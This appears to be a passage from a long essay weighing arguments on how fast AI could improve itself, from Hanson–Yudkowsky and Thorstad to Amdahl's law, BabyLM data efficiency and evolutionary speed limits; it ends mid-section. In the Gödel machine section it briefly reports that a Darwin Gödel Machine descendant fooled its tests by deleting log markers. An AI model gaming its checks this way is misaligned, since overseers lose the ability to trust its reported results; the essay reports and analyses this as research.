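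Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their argument suggests. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said he meant some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology. He added that his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson also expects an enormous acceleration. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Hanson thinks intelligent machines could make the economy double every month, which would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year.

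Hanson denies that one project would do this alone. He said in 2011 that Edinburgh gained from its early start in the Industrial Revolution, but that it needed a large economy around it and other places could copy what it did. His argument is therefore mostly about who gets ahead, and it gives little reason to expect slower progress overall. AI systems might even be good at producing many small insights.

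In *Foom Update*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that recent AI systems gave little support to the idea of a machine that becomes powerful by improving itself. AlphaEvolve has since helped improve the training of the model it runs on, but it did so with the engineers and computers of a large company, Google. That looks more like what Hanson expected than like the lone project Yudkowsky had in mind.

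### Ideas that become harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against runaway growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would find progress increasingly difficult, as researchers in other fields have, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell from over forty to less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend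 known as Moore's law, but the research needed to sustain it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

The chip example also supports the other side, since progress didn't slow down. Research became about 7 per cent less productive each year, and companies made up for it by doing more research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, which would cover the whole eighteenfold rise in under a year. But faster progress would also use up the easy ideas faster, so it is fairer to count by doublings than by years. There were about 21 doublings, and each took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Whether AI would add more effort than that with each doubling depends on the returns to research.

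Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He points out that if intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

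But whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale. In Elo ratings, a 100-point lead gives a player odds of about 1.8 to 1, a 200-point lead gives 3.2 to 1, and a 400-point lead gives 10 to 1. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the more general point that whether intelligence grows faster than exponentially often depends on how one measures it. Measurements over a limited period also cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. These problems apply equally to Thorstad's argument from performance and to any forecast that extends a steep curve, and they weaken both.

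Thorstad is more persuasive when he examines the evidence for explosive growth. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas had not yet been found. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

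Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* relies on recalcitrance, his term for how much design effort it takes to produce the next unit of improvement. In his model, intelligence grows explosively because recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent. To support this, he supposes that AI had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was nowhere near constant, so this history suggests that recalcitrance rises.

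A curve can also look explosive for a long time and then flatten. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to past growth, predicted that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad has good reasons to doubt that progress will keep accelerating, but they are much weaker reasons to expect AI to improve no faster than people do. He remarks that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. That rise would still be far faster than anything in human history or evolution. In a related reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying. *The Dynamics of Intelligence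 Explosions* adds that even a linear speed-up might make AI research dangerously fast.

### Experiments take time

Hutter quotes a short argument for runaway growth that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems as capable as people take over the research. After two years the systems run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

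The argument assumes that the whole job speeds up when the thinking does. Suppose one of the original two years is spent thinking and the other is spent building factories and running tests, which take as long as before. Successive doublings would then take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, and none would ever take less than a year.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the job goes faster by a factor of

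1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a task can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 10,000 workers finish it just under ten times as fast. Thorstad uses the word "bottleneck" for the part that doesn't speed up, and notes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the law to AI laboratories in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects a period of rapid progress, but thinks it will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He writes that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He thinks three kinds of friction will make the loop "lossy".

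One argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. By his estimate, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

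Lambert's second concern is supervision. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, and some can get more from thirty or forty, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to produce similar ideas. The last constraint is that computing power is scarce and people decide who gets it. A company may let agents run small experiments freely, but it is unlikely to let them use billions of dollars' worth of computing unsupervised.

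Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to channel 10,000 agents at one problem. OpenAI has since done so, with its Navier–Stokes proof. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this, since the agents needed no laboratory and could check the finished proof in Lean. We also don't know how much it helped to use so many agents. The estimate that a single agent would have needed a century comes from multiplying the number of agents by the hours they worked. If many of them repeated each other's work, a thousand agents might have finished nearly as soon. There is nothing like Lean for checking whether a new way of training models is better. Someone has to train a model to find out, so I expect Lambert's frictions to last longest where tests are slow or expensive.

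Online comments on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper debate the value of extra copies. One co-author imagines a laboratory that can duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. He thinks the copies would be worth roughly as much as the same number of new recruits, because they could retrain and find new ideas, while a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replies that the copies would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science often advances through disagreement. The critic is surely right about a thousand identical copies working in the same way. It is less clear how much of the problem would remain if the copies had different training.

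### Limits that apply to every learner

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning, published in the 1990s, shows that no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, suppose a learner has seen the answers to six of ten yes-or-no questions. There are sixteen possible sets of answers to the other four. If all sixteen are equally likely, the learner's guesses will get two right on average, however it chooses them. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search.

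Yampolskiy concludes that a search through all possible minds is hopeless, because we have no information to narrow it down. But that follows only if every problem is equally likely. In such a world, the past would be no guide to the future, and natural selection could not have produced a useful brain. This argument applies equally to AI systems, humans and evolution, so it has no bearing on which is fastest.

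A learner needs some assumptions about which patterns to expect, known as its inductive bias. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers an argument that this rules out a fully general learner, because a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what can be learned. He answers that a community can try many biases and keep one that fits. He says science makes progress even though individual scientists often have the wrong bias.

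Lower bounds on the number of examples tell us more about speed. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, and has to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists describe how rich the set of candidate rules is by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into yes and no in every possible way. In the worst case, any learner needs a number of examples on the order of

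(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

Once the set of possible rules is fixed, a learner needs about twice as many examples to halve its error rate, however clever its method. Starting with a smaller set reduces the number of examples needed, but this requires already knowing something about the answer. People get some of this knowledge from evolution and their teachers, and a new AI model can get it from an earlier one.

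A similar bound applies to testing whether a change was an improvement. Suppose a new version of a chess program wins either 50 or 55 per cent of its games against the old one, with no draws. Telling which, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, takes about 1,100 games. Telling 50 from 51 per cent takes about 27,000. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so smaller improvements are much harder to detect.

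This limit is the same for every learner when measured in games, but not in time. AlphaZero played 27,000 games about every 20 seconds during its 2017 training. At the median rate for players who later become grandmasters, that many games would take about 475 years. AI therefore has a huge advantage wherever it can run the trials in parallel on a computer. Its advantage is much smaller in fields such as medicine, where a trial of five-year survival takes five years however many patients join.

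### Proving that a change is an improvement

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether the way a program maps inputs to outputs has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a system searching through arbitrary programs couldn't test whether any of them was intelligent.

But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. People often prove things about particular programs, and a system can reject any program it can't assess. The theorem also doesn't cover tests with a time limit. One can find out whether a program solves a thousand set problems within an hour by running it for an hour. The theorem applies to human programmers too, and natural selection has always acted on what organisms do, without any proofs about them.

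A system could nevertheless require proof before changing itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with a goal and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and its own code, and it spends part of its time searching for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that changing now has a higher expected value than keeping its current code and searching further. The value of searching further includes the value of any better change it might find later, so each change it makes is the best available choice if the axioms are true.

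The proofs are hard to find. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force methods, which are optimal in theory but far too slow in practice. A string of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of code, has about 10³⁰ possible values. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. The machine would also have to pass up any improvement it couldn't prove, and nobody can currently prove how a large language model will behave after retraining. The Darwin Gödel Machine is practical because it replaces the proofs with tests, but a system can fool tests, as the machine's descendant did by deleting the log markers.

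A system that requires proof has a further problem when it builds a successor. Suppose it reasons in a consistent formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. So T can't prove that everything it proves is true, because it could then prove every statement, including false ones.

Suppose that the successor will also act on whatever it can prove in T. To approve it in advance, the first system would have to show that everything the successor proves will be true, but T can't establish this. The first system could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor could then only approve one that uses a still weaker system, and so on. If the chain contained 100 weaker formal systems, the process would stop after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called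 this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

A system's inability to prove its own methods sound is an obstacle only for a designer who wants proof that all of a successor's future reasoning will be correct. Mathematicians can't prove their own methods sound either, but they still train students. A designer who insisted on this proof for safety would have to go slowly, but AI companies work without it, as people and natural selection always have. Smaller changes can avoid the problem entirely. For example, a system can prove that a faster sorting routine works without proving anything about its own soundness.

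### Can a learner improve without limit?

Yampolskiy describes three kinds of programs that change themselves. The first kind only alters its appearance, as computer viruses do to avoid detection. The second improves its settings within a fixed design. The third, the recursive self-improver, can replace its design repeatedly and gets better at doing so. In 2015 he knew of no working example of the third kind. He calls the process indirect when people and programs improve the next program together, as they do in most AI development now.

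Programs that improve within a fixed design often run out of gains quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that optimises its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more it would stop improving, with a total gain of about 24 per cent.

He also offers a general proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can't solve a problem, changes itself, and then solves it, the change was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. This argument proves far too much, because it also implies that a child who learns long division could do it before learning it.

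Yampolskiy takes another limit from Matt Mahoney, on how much information a self-improving program can gain. Anyone who has the first version and knows the number n can reconstruct the nth version by running the process n times. The shortest description of the nth version is therefore at most about log₂ n bits longer than that of the first. After a million rounds, the program has gained at most about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

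But the length of a description is a poor guide to ability. AlphaZero's chess knowledge came almost entirely from its training code and the rules of chess, which are quite short, yet it went from making random moves to beating Stockfish. The bound also assumes a sealed system, whereas a system that can run experiments or read what others write takes in new information.

Yampolskiy also worries that a system may become too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. That would prevent some kinds of redesign, but the system could still improve. Natural selection improved brains without anyone understanding how they worked, and engineers regularly train networks whose workings they can't explain.

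Hall asks whether a learner above some level of ability, which he calls universality, can improve without limit. The sceptical view, known as the bootstrap fallacy, is that no such level exists. Chimpanzees learn a lot but will never build even a chimp-level AI. For half a century, programs designed to improve themselves had stalled, even the most promising ones, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko.

Hall objects that, by the same logic, evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds, should have stalled at single-celled life. His main argument is that science has kept learning even though each scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies. He reasons that if we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them that does what the scientific community does.

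Hall may well be right, but learning without limit can still be slow. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, but it takes 12,367 of them to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20.

He did expect a slow start. He thought the first human-level AIs would each need a supercomputer and would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In his view, only a community of AIs at the level of research scientists could begin to improve without limit. The prediction about programmers now looks wrong, since even Lambert, a sceptic, writes of superhuman coding assistants. Going from one capable AI to a community is also much quicker than it would be for people, because AIs can be copied.

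### How high is the ceiling?

Faster thinking alone may not make a mind much more capable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's example of a dog that would never beat a decent human at chess, however much we sped up its thinking. Hutter agrees that speed and intelligence are different. If we sped up a simulated society and everything around it equally, its members wouldn't notice any change.

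Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Skill at noughts and crosses does, since nobody can play better than a perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take far too much computing. For intelligence in general, Hutter uses a measure from zero to one that averages how well an agent achieves its goals over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, and some agents score higher than others. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, so real systems can get closer to that score but never reach it.

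Even when a score has a maximum, a change of scale can make its growth look explosive. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises towards a perfect 1. If we report 1/(1 − I) instead, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is usually more sensible, although he allows that a tiny advantage might sometimes decide who wins.

A ceiling does little to slow a learner until the learner gets close to it. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the human level and growth follows the standard S-shaped curve, in which the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At ten times the human level, the learner would still be growing at 99 per cent of its original percentage rate. Yampolskiy lists every obstacle he could find but concedes that we are probably very far from the upper bounds.

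Some sources of progress are closer to physical limits than others. Thorstad notes that the best chips already use transistors only about ten times the width of an atom, so making them smaller will not work for much longer. Progress can still come from better algorithms and more chips.

Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum, but he can't rule it out. Chess at least shows that long practice is no evidence of being near it. People had studied the game for centuries, yet the best players turned out to be far below the level a program could reach.

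## The view that the comparison with evolution and human learning misleads

Both sides so far have drawn on human history. Yudkowsky argued from the short step between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, and Hall from the long record of science. Other writers think these comparisons tell us little about AI. Some of their objections suggest faster progress rather than slower.

### The jump in human history

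Critics most often attack the comparison between AI training and natural selection. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, but humans then went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time, with hardly any further contribution from selection. Training resembles selection in that it makes many small changes and keeps what scores well. Proponents argue that training might therefore also slowly produce a system that learns by its own methods, and that this system might then improve far faster than training ever improved it.

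The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he observes that people reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. With their machines, people now fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more. He adds that the jump doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since people don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them. His main worry is that an AI's good behaviour would not survive the jump, but his argument about speed doesn't depend on that.

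### What evolution threw away

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step.

Culture let people avoid some of this waste by passing on what they learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned passed to the next, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. In his account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the sudden change was that their learning began to accumulate across generations.

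AI developers have no such reserve to release, because training directly changes the numbers that the finished model uses. To recreate evolution's situation, a developer would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more resources than the outer one that shapes it, and then delete nearly everything the inner process learned. Pope thinks nobody would do this, even to improve performance. He notes that OpenAI tuned GPT-4 partly on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and he doubts that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final training run. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers have nothing to learn.

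Developers discard the results of earlier training when they train a new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses so much more computation than the last that the earlier runs add up to little. Genewein and colleagues give a growth rate of about fourfold a year for the largest runs, which supports his answer. With one run a year, all the earlier runs together come to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or a third of the newest one. Perfect reuse would therefore be like having a third more computation, far less than a factor of 100,000.

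That factor is only an illustration. Pope assumes that one adjustment in a brain gains at least as much as one round of selection, and the share of those gains that survives in culture is a guess. If that share were one in a billion, culture would barely outpace selection. But his explanation of the jump requires only that culture be much faster than selection, so it undercuts Soares's analogy even if the true factor is far below 100,000.

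### Could AI open a gap of its own?

Passing on knowledge can't have been enough by itself to cause the jump in human progress. The physicist David Deutsch points out that our ancestors were copying each other's clothes and campfires before anatomically modern humans existed, and that little changed for hundreds of thousands of years afterwards. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, blames cultures that trained children not to have new ideas. His explanation would be hard to test, but any explanation of the jump has to account for the delay.

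Steven Byrnes gives the best answer to Pope along these lines in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He argues that progress takes three things: people must produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope deals mainly with the first. Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. An AI that could do this in any subject might go far beyond what people know, and we could not tell how far by counting its new experiments.

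Byrnes also notes that the publicly available models of the time could build on their own conclusions only within a context window, the limited text a model can consider at once. Whatever a model works out there is then lost unless someone saves it or trains on it. This looks rather like the waste that Pope describes in animals, but the amount lost is surely much smaller, since companies don't use a billion times as much computation to run models as to train them. Pope also mentions several methods that already train models on text written by models.

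Pope allows two routes to very fast progress: AI systems could take over AI research, or they could gather their own training data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human jump. But he also says that people have never been able to change the design of their brains, so human evolution contains no example of the first route and can't be used to estimate its speed. Genewein and colleagues say that AI systems doing AI research could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. They expect frictions to end this growth at some point, but they say that point is unknown because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

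Pope's argument is also more about suddenness than speed. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5-fold), higher spending (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold), and round the result down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective computation. At that pace, effective computation would grow 100,000-fold in five years. Reasoning may improve much less than these resources grow, but AI could still change enormously within a few years while staying on its existing trend.

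### A child's words and a model's

Sceptics have a more concrete objection about sample efficiency, meaning how much data a learner needs. Children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Large language models typically train on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 20,000 times what a child hears by that age.

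Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has tried to close this gap. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the usual gap at three or four orders of magnitude. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. In 2025 the organisers also limited the total number of words a model sees, counting repeats, to 100 million in the first track and one billion in the second. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limits for 2026.

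One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best results Bazin and colleagues found were 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, both from the model GPT-BERT. Individual people score about 90 per cent.

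| Competition and track | Best new entry, language tasks | Best GPT-BERT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 2025, 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |

The table gives average scores on a wider set of language tasks, from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, under the new limits, and no new entry trained on 100 million words beat it. The fourth competition, announced for this year's EMNLP conference (BabyLM, 2026), adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the competition's leaderboard by 6 May was 80.75 per cent, in the 100-million-word track. GPT-BERT had already reached 86 per cent. These results do not suggest that the remaining gap is closing quickly.

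The gap looks larger on some tests than on others. Charpentier and colleagues found that some small models were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the grammar test BLiMP, so training on much more text seems to add little to a model's command of common grammar. Rarer constructions seem harder to learn from little text. For example, to turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", although "is" comes first. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized amounts of text don't reliably learn this rule. On one set of question-forming tests, the models did little better than chance, and increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

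Comparing children and models by word count is also unfair to both. A BabyLM entrant can go through 100 million words ten times, which is 20 times the child's total exposure. But only about 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's winning training mix in 2024 was speech directed at children, and a child gets gestures and things to look at along with the words. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues describe, a small model trained on 4.3 million words had the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They infer that children and language models learn in different ways.

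Needing many examples doesn't slow a learner much when they are easy to get, as AlphaZero's games were, and AI companies already have trillions of words of text. They can also copy the trained model. If a model trained on a trillion words were copied 20,000 times, that would come to 50 million words per copy, the same as for one child. But the copies would all know the same things, unlike 20,000 children who had each learned something different.

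### Is training a childhood or an evolution?

The ratio of 20,000 compares a model's training with a childhood, but a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out grammar from evidence alone, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. If he is right, evolution supplied some of what children need to learn grammar, and counting the words they hear leaves that out. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results neither refute Chomsky nor prove him right.

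Pope prefers to compare AI training with human learning within a lifetime, because brains learn from rewards and prediction errors throughout life, whereas selection only alters genes from one generation to the next. He claims only that this comparison is more informative than the one with evolution, which he considers a very low bar. Soares instead compares training to natural selection.

The result depends heavily on whether AI training is compared with childhood or with evolution. A three-month training run would be 20 times as fast as a five-year childhood, but two billion times as fast as the 500 million years over which nervous systems evolved. The larger figure overstates the model's speed, since the model learns from text written by people with evolved brains and so starts with much of what evolution and culture achieved. The smaller figure leaves out the time evolution took to produce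 the child's brain.

A third possibility is that training does part of the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, and that the counterpart of lifetime learning is what a finished model picks up from examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the BabyLM models this way but concluded that the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from a prompt. They cite a finding that the necessary mechanisms form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. So part of the text a large model reads seems to build the ability to learn, as evolution did, and only the rest should be compared with the child's 50 million words. Nobody knows how to divide the text between the two, so "AI learns so many times faster than people" has no single meaning, even once we choose whether to measure in words or in years.

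### Minds that differ only in speed

Deutsch rejects another assumption, that machines could come to surpass people as far as people surpass insects. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever another computer does, given enough time and memory. Brains are computers of this kind, so people can think anything a machine can, and technology can make up any difference in speed or memory.

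The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the brain's limits are speed and memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper already do. If Rees means something else, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world can't be explained, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

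Commenters on that page object that a large enough quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. One says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute a gigantic number by hand, but he wouldn't understand the result. A defender replies that Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing. But if they differ, the proof that computers are universal doesn't show that people can explain everything. Deutsch would need a separate argument for that, and the charge of supernaturalism isn't one, since everything in a world could have an explanation even if people couldn't grasp all of them.

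Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, he has conceded most of what matters for rates of improvement. A machine that thought like a person but 1,000 times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Deutsch answers that the same technology will speed up human thought. In his podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel doubts that anyone can expand brains so easily. And if the upgrades for people came 20 years after the machines, each machine would by then have done 20,000 years of thinking.

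Deutsch's own account of history also implies that minds with the same range can improve at very different rates. He holds that people in static societies made almost no progress even though they had fully human brains, while people since the Enlightenment have made a great deal.

### Whose improvement is it?

In November 2026, Salvaggio (2026) asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. A model gets better at whatever its training rewards, but people choose the rewards and write the tests. Klainerman likewise stresses that current systems improve against objectives "supplied by us", and asks what objective could have led a system to invent calculus or the theory of evolution. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the parts but nobody has combined them into a cell that keeps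 itself going.

Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence that those agents still needed people to direct them, but weaker evidence about how fast people and agents can improve AI together. Salvaggio also reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. He objects that these benchmarks cover only work that a computer can mark, and that Anthropic, which commissioned the report, did not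 allow the most useful evidence to be published.

People don't choose all their own goals and tests either. Evolution gave them pain and hunger, and teachers set their exams, yet we still say a student has improved. A system can therefore improve quickly without having a self in Salvaggio's sense. The objection matters more for the part of the fraction that measures the resources used. If a thousand researchers choose the goals, design the tests and decide which results to trust, their working hours are part of those resources. If we count only the machines' time, we credit the AI with the researchers' work.

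## How fast natural selection can improve a mind

Natural selection needs no researchers to choose goals or mark tests, but a better gene variant replaces an older one only if animals with the older one die early or have fewer young. No species has unlimited young to lose. Since the 1950s biologists have tried to calculate from this fact how fast selection can work, and their answers differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

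### What it costs to replace a gene variant

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made the first estimate in 1957. Suppose a share p of the population carries a new variant, and animals without it are less likely to survive by a small fraction s. In each generation, lacking the variant kills about s(1 − p) of the population. Haldane called these selective deaths. Meanwhile the variant's share rises by about sp(1 − p). A blog post, *Selection As Noisy Channel*, gives the short derivation. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/p, and adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

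total selective deaths = −ln(p₀) × population size

The total number of selective deaths needed to spread a beneficial variant does not depend on its advantage, s, because a larger advantage means more deaths per generation but fewer generations. *Haldane’s Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) gives the example of a population of 1,000 in which one animal carries the variant. If s is 1 per cent, lacking the variant kills about ten animals in the first generation, and 6,900 in total by the time every animal has it.

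The formula holds for organisms with one copy of each gene. Animals have two, which usually raises the number of deaths each replacement requires, and Haldane took 30 times the population size as typical. He also guessed that selective deaths could amount to at most a tenth of a species per generation. Several replacements can happen at once, but they share that limit, so they would average at most one every 300 generations.

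In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that mammals had been replacing a letter of their DNA about every 1.8 years, more than a hundred times faster than Haldane's limit allowed. He concluded that most of the changes were neutral. Neutral changes make no difference to survival, so they spread by chance and require no selective deaths.

Haldane's cost of selection has held up better than his limit of one replacement every 300 generations. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, explain that he compared the average animal with an ideal one that had every favourable variant, and no such animal is likely to exist. In 1970 Warren Ewens used the best animal likely to be alive instead, which cut the interval to about 20 generations. A year later Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately derived a limit from the number of surplus offspring. If each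 adult has k young that would survive without selection, replacements must be at least −ln(p₀)/ln(k) generations apart on average, where p₀ is the variant's starting frequency. For a variant that starts in one animal in 10,000, that is 97 generations when k is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's assumed selection intensity of one tenth, and 13 when k is 2.

The figure of a tenth may be far too low. Matheson and colleagues analysed an experiment on 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, under eight growing conditions, and found that between 8.5 and 95 per cent of the deaths were selective. This doesn't give us the figure for apes, but it shows that a tenth is not a general upper limit. They conclude that there is no general formula for the speed limit, because it depends on when in life selection and crowding each act.

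### Three bits from sixteen young

The limit on spare young can also be expressed in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose each pair of animals has 16 young and two survive to breed. The survivors are an eighth of those born, so selection can at most multiply a hereditary type's share of the population by eight in one generation. That is three doublings, or log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. A type that starts as one animal in 4,096 therefore needs at least four generations to take over. Nei and Felsenstein's formula gives the same answer with k equal to 8. Real selection achieves less because many deaths are accidents.

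In 1995 Robert Worden argued that, over the long run, a species can gain no more than log₂(n/2) bits of information per generation, where n is the number of young per pair. The limit applies with or without sexual reproduction. It is a few bits at most, and these have to cover the immune system and everything else as well as the brain. Worden counts information in observable traits. A population gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the typical spread of its body weights narrows from 10 kilograms to 5. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), he defends the result but grants that his mathematics was not rigorous.

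He was answering the physicist David MacKay, who had reached a very different result in 1999. In MacKay's model, a genome has G positions, each either right or wrong, and an organism's fitness is the number it has right. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes (recombination), it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

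If 10,000 positions in a genome are set at random, the average organism has 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 40 more right than the whole population. Without recombination, the survivors soon descend from a few of the fittest organisms and are nearly identical, so further improvement depends on new mutations. With recombination, parents that have different positions right produce children whose scores spread out again, so the next round of selection works almost as well as the last. In a large population, nearly every position would be right after about 250 generations, an average gain of 40 bits per generation.

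### Why Worden and MacKay disagree

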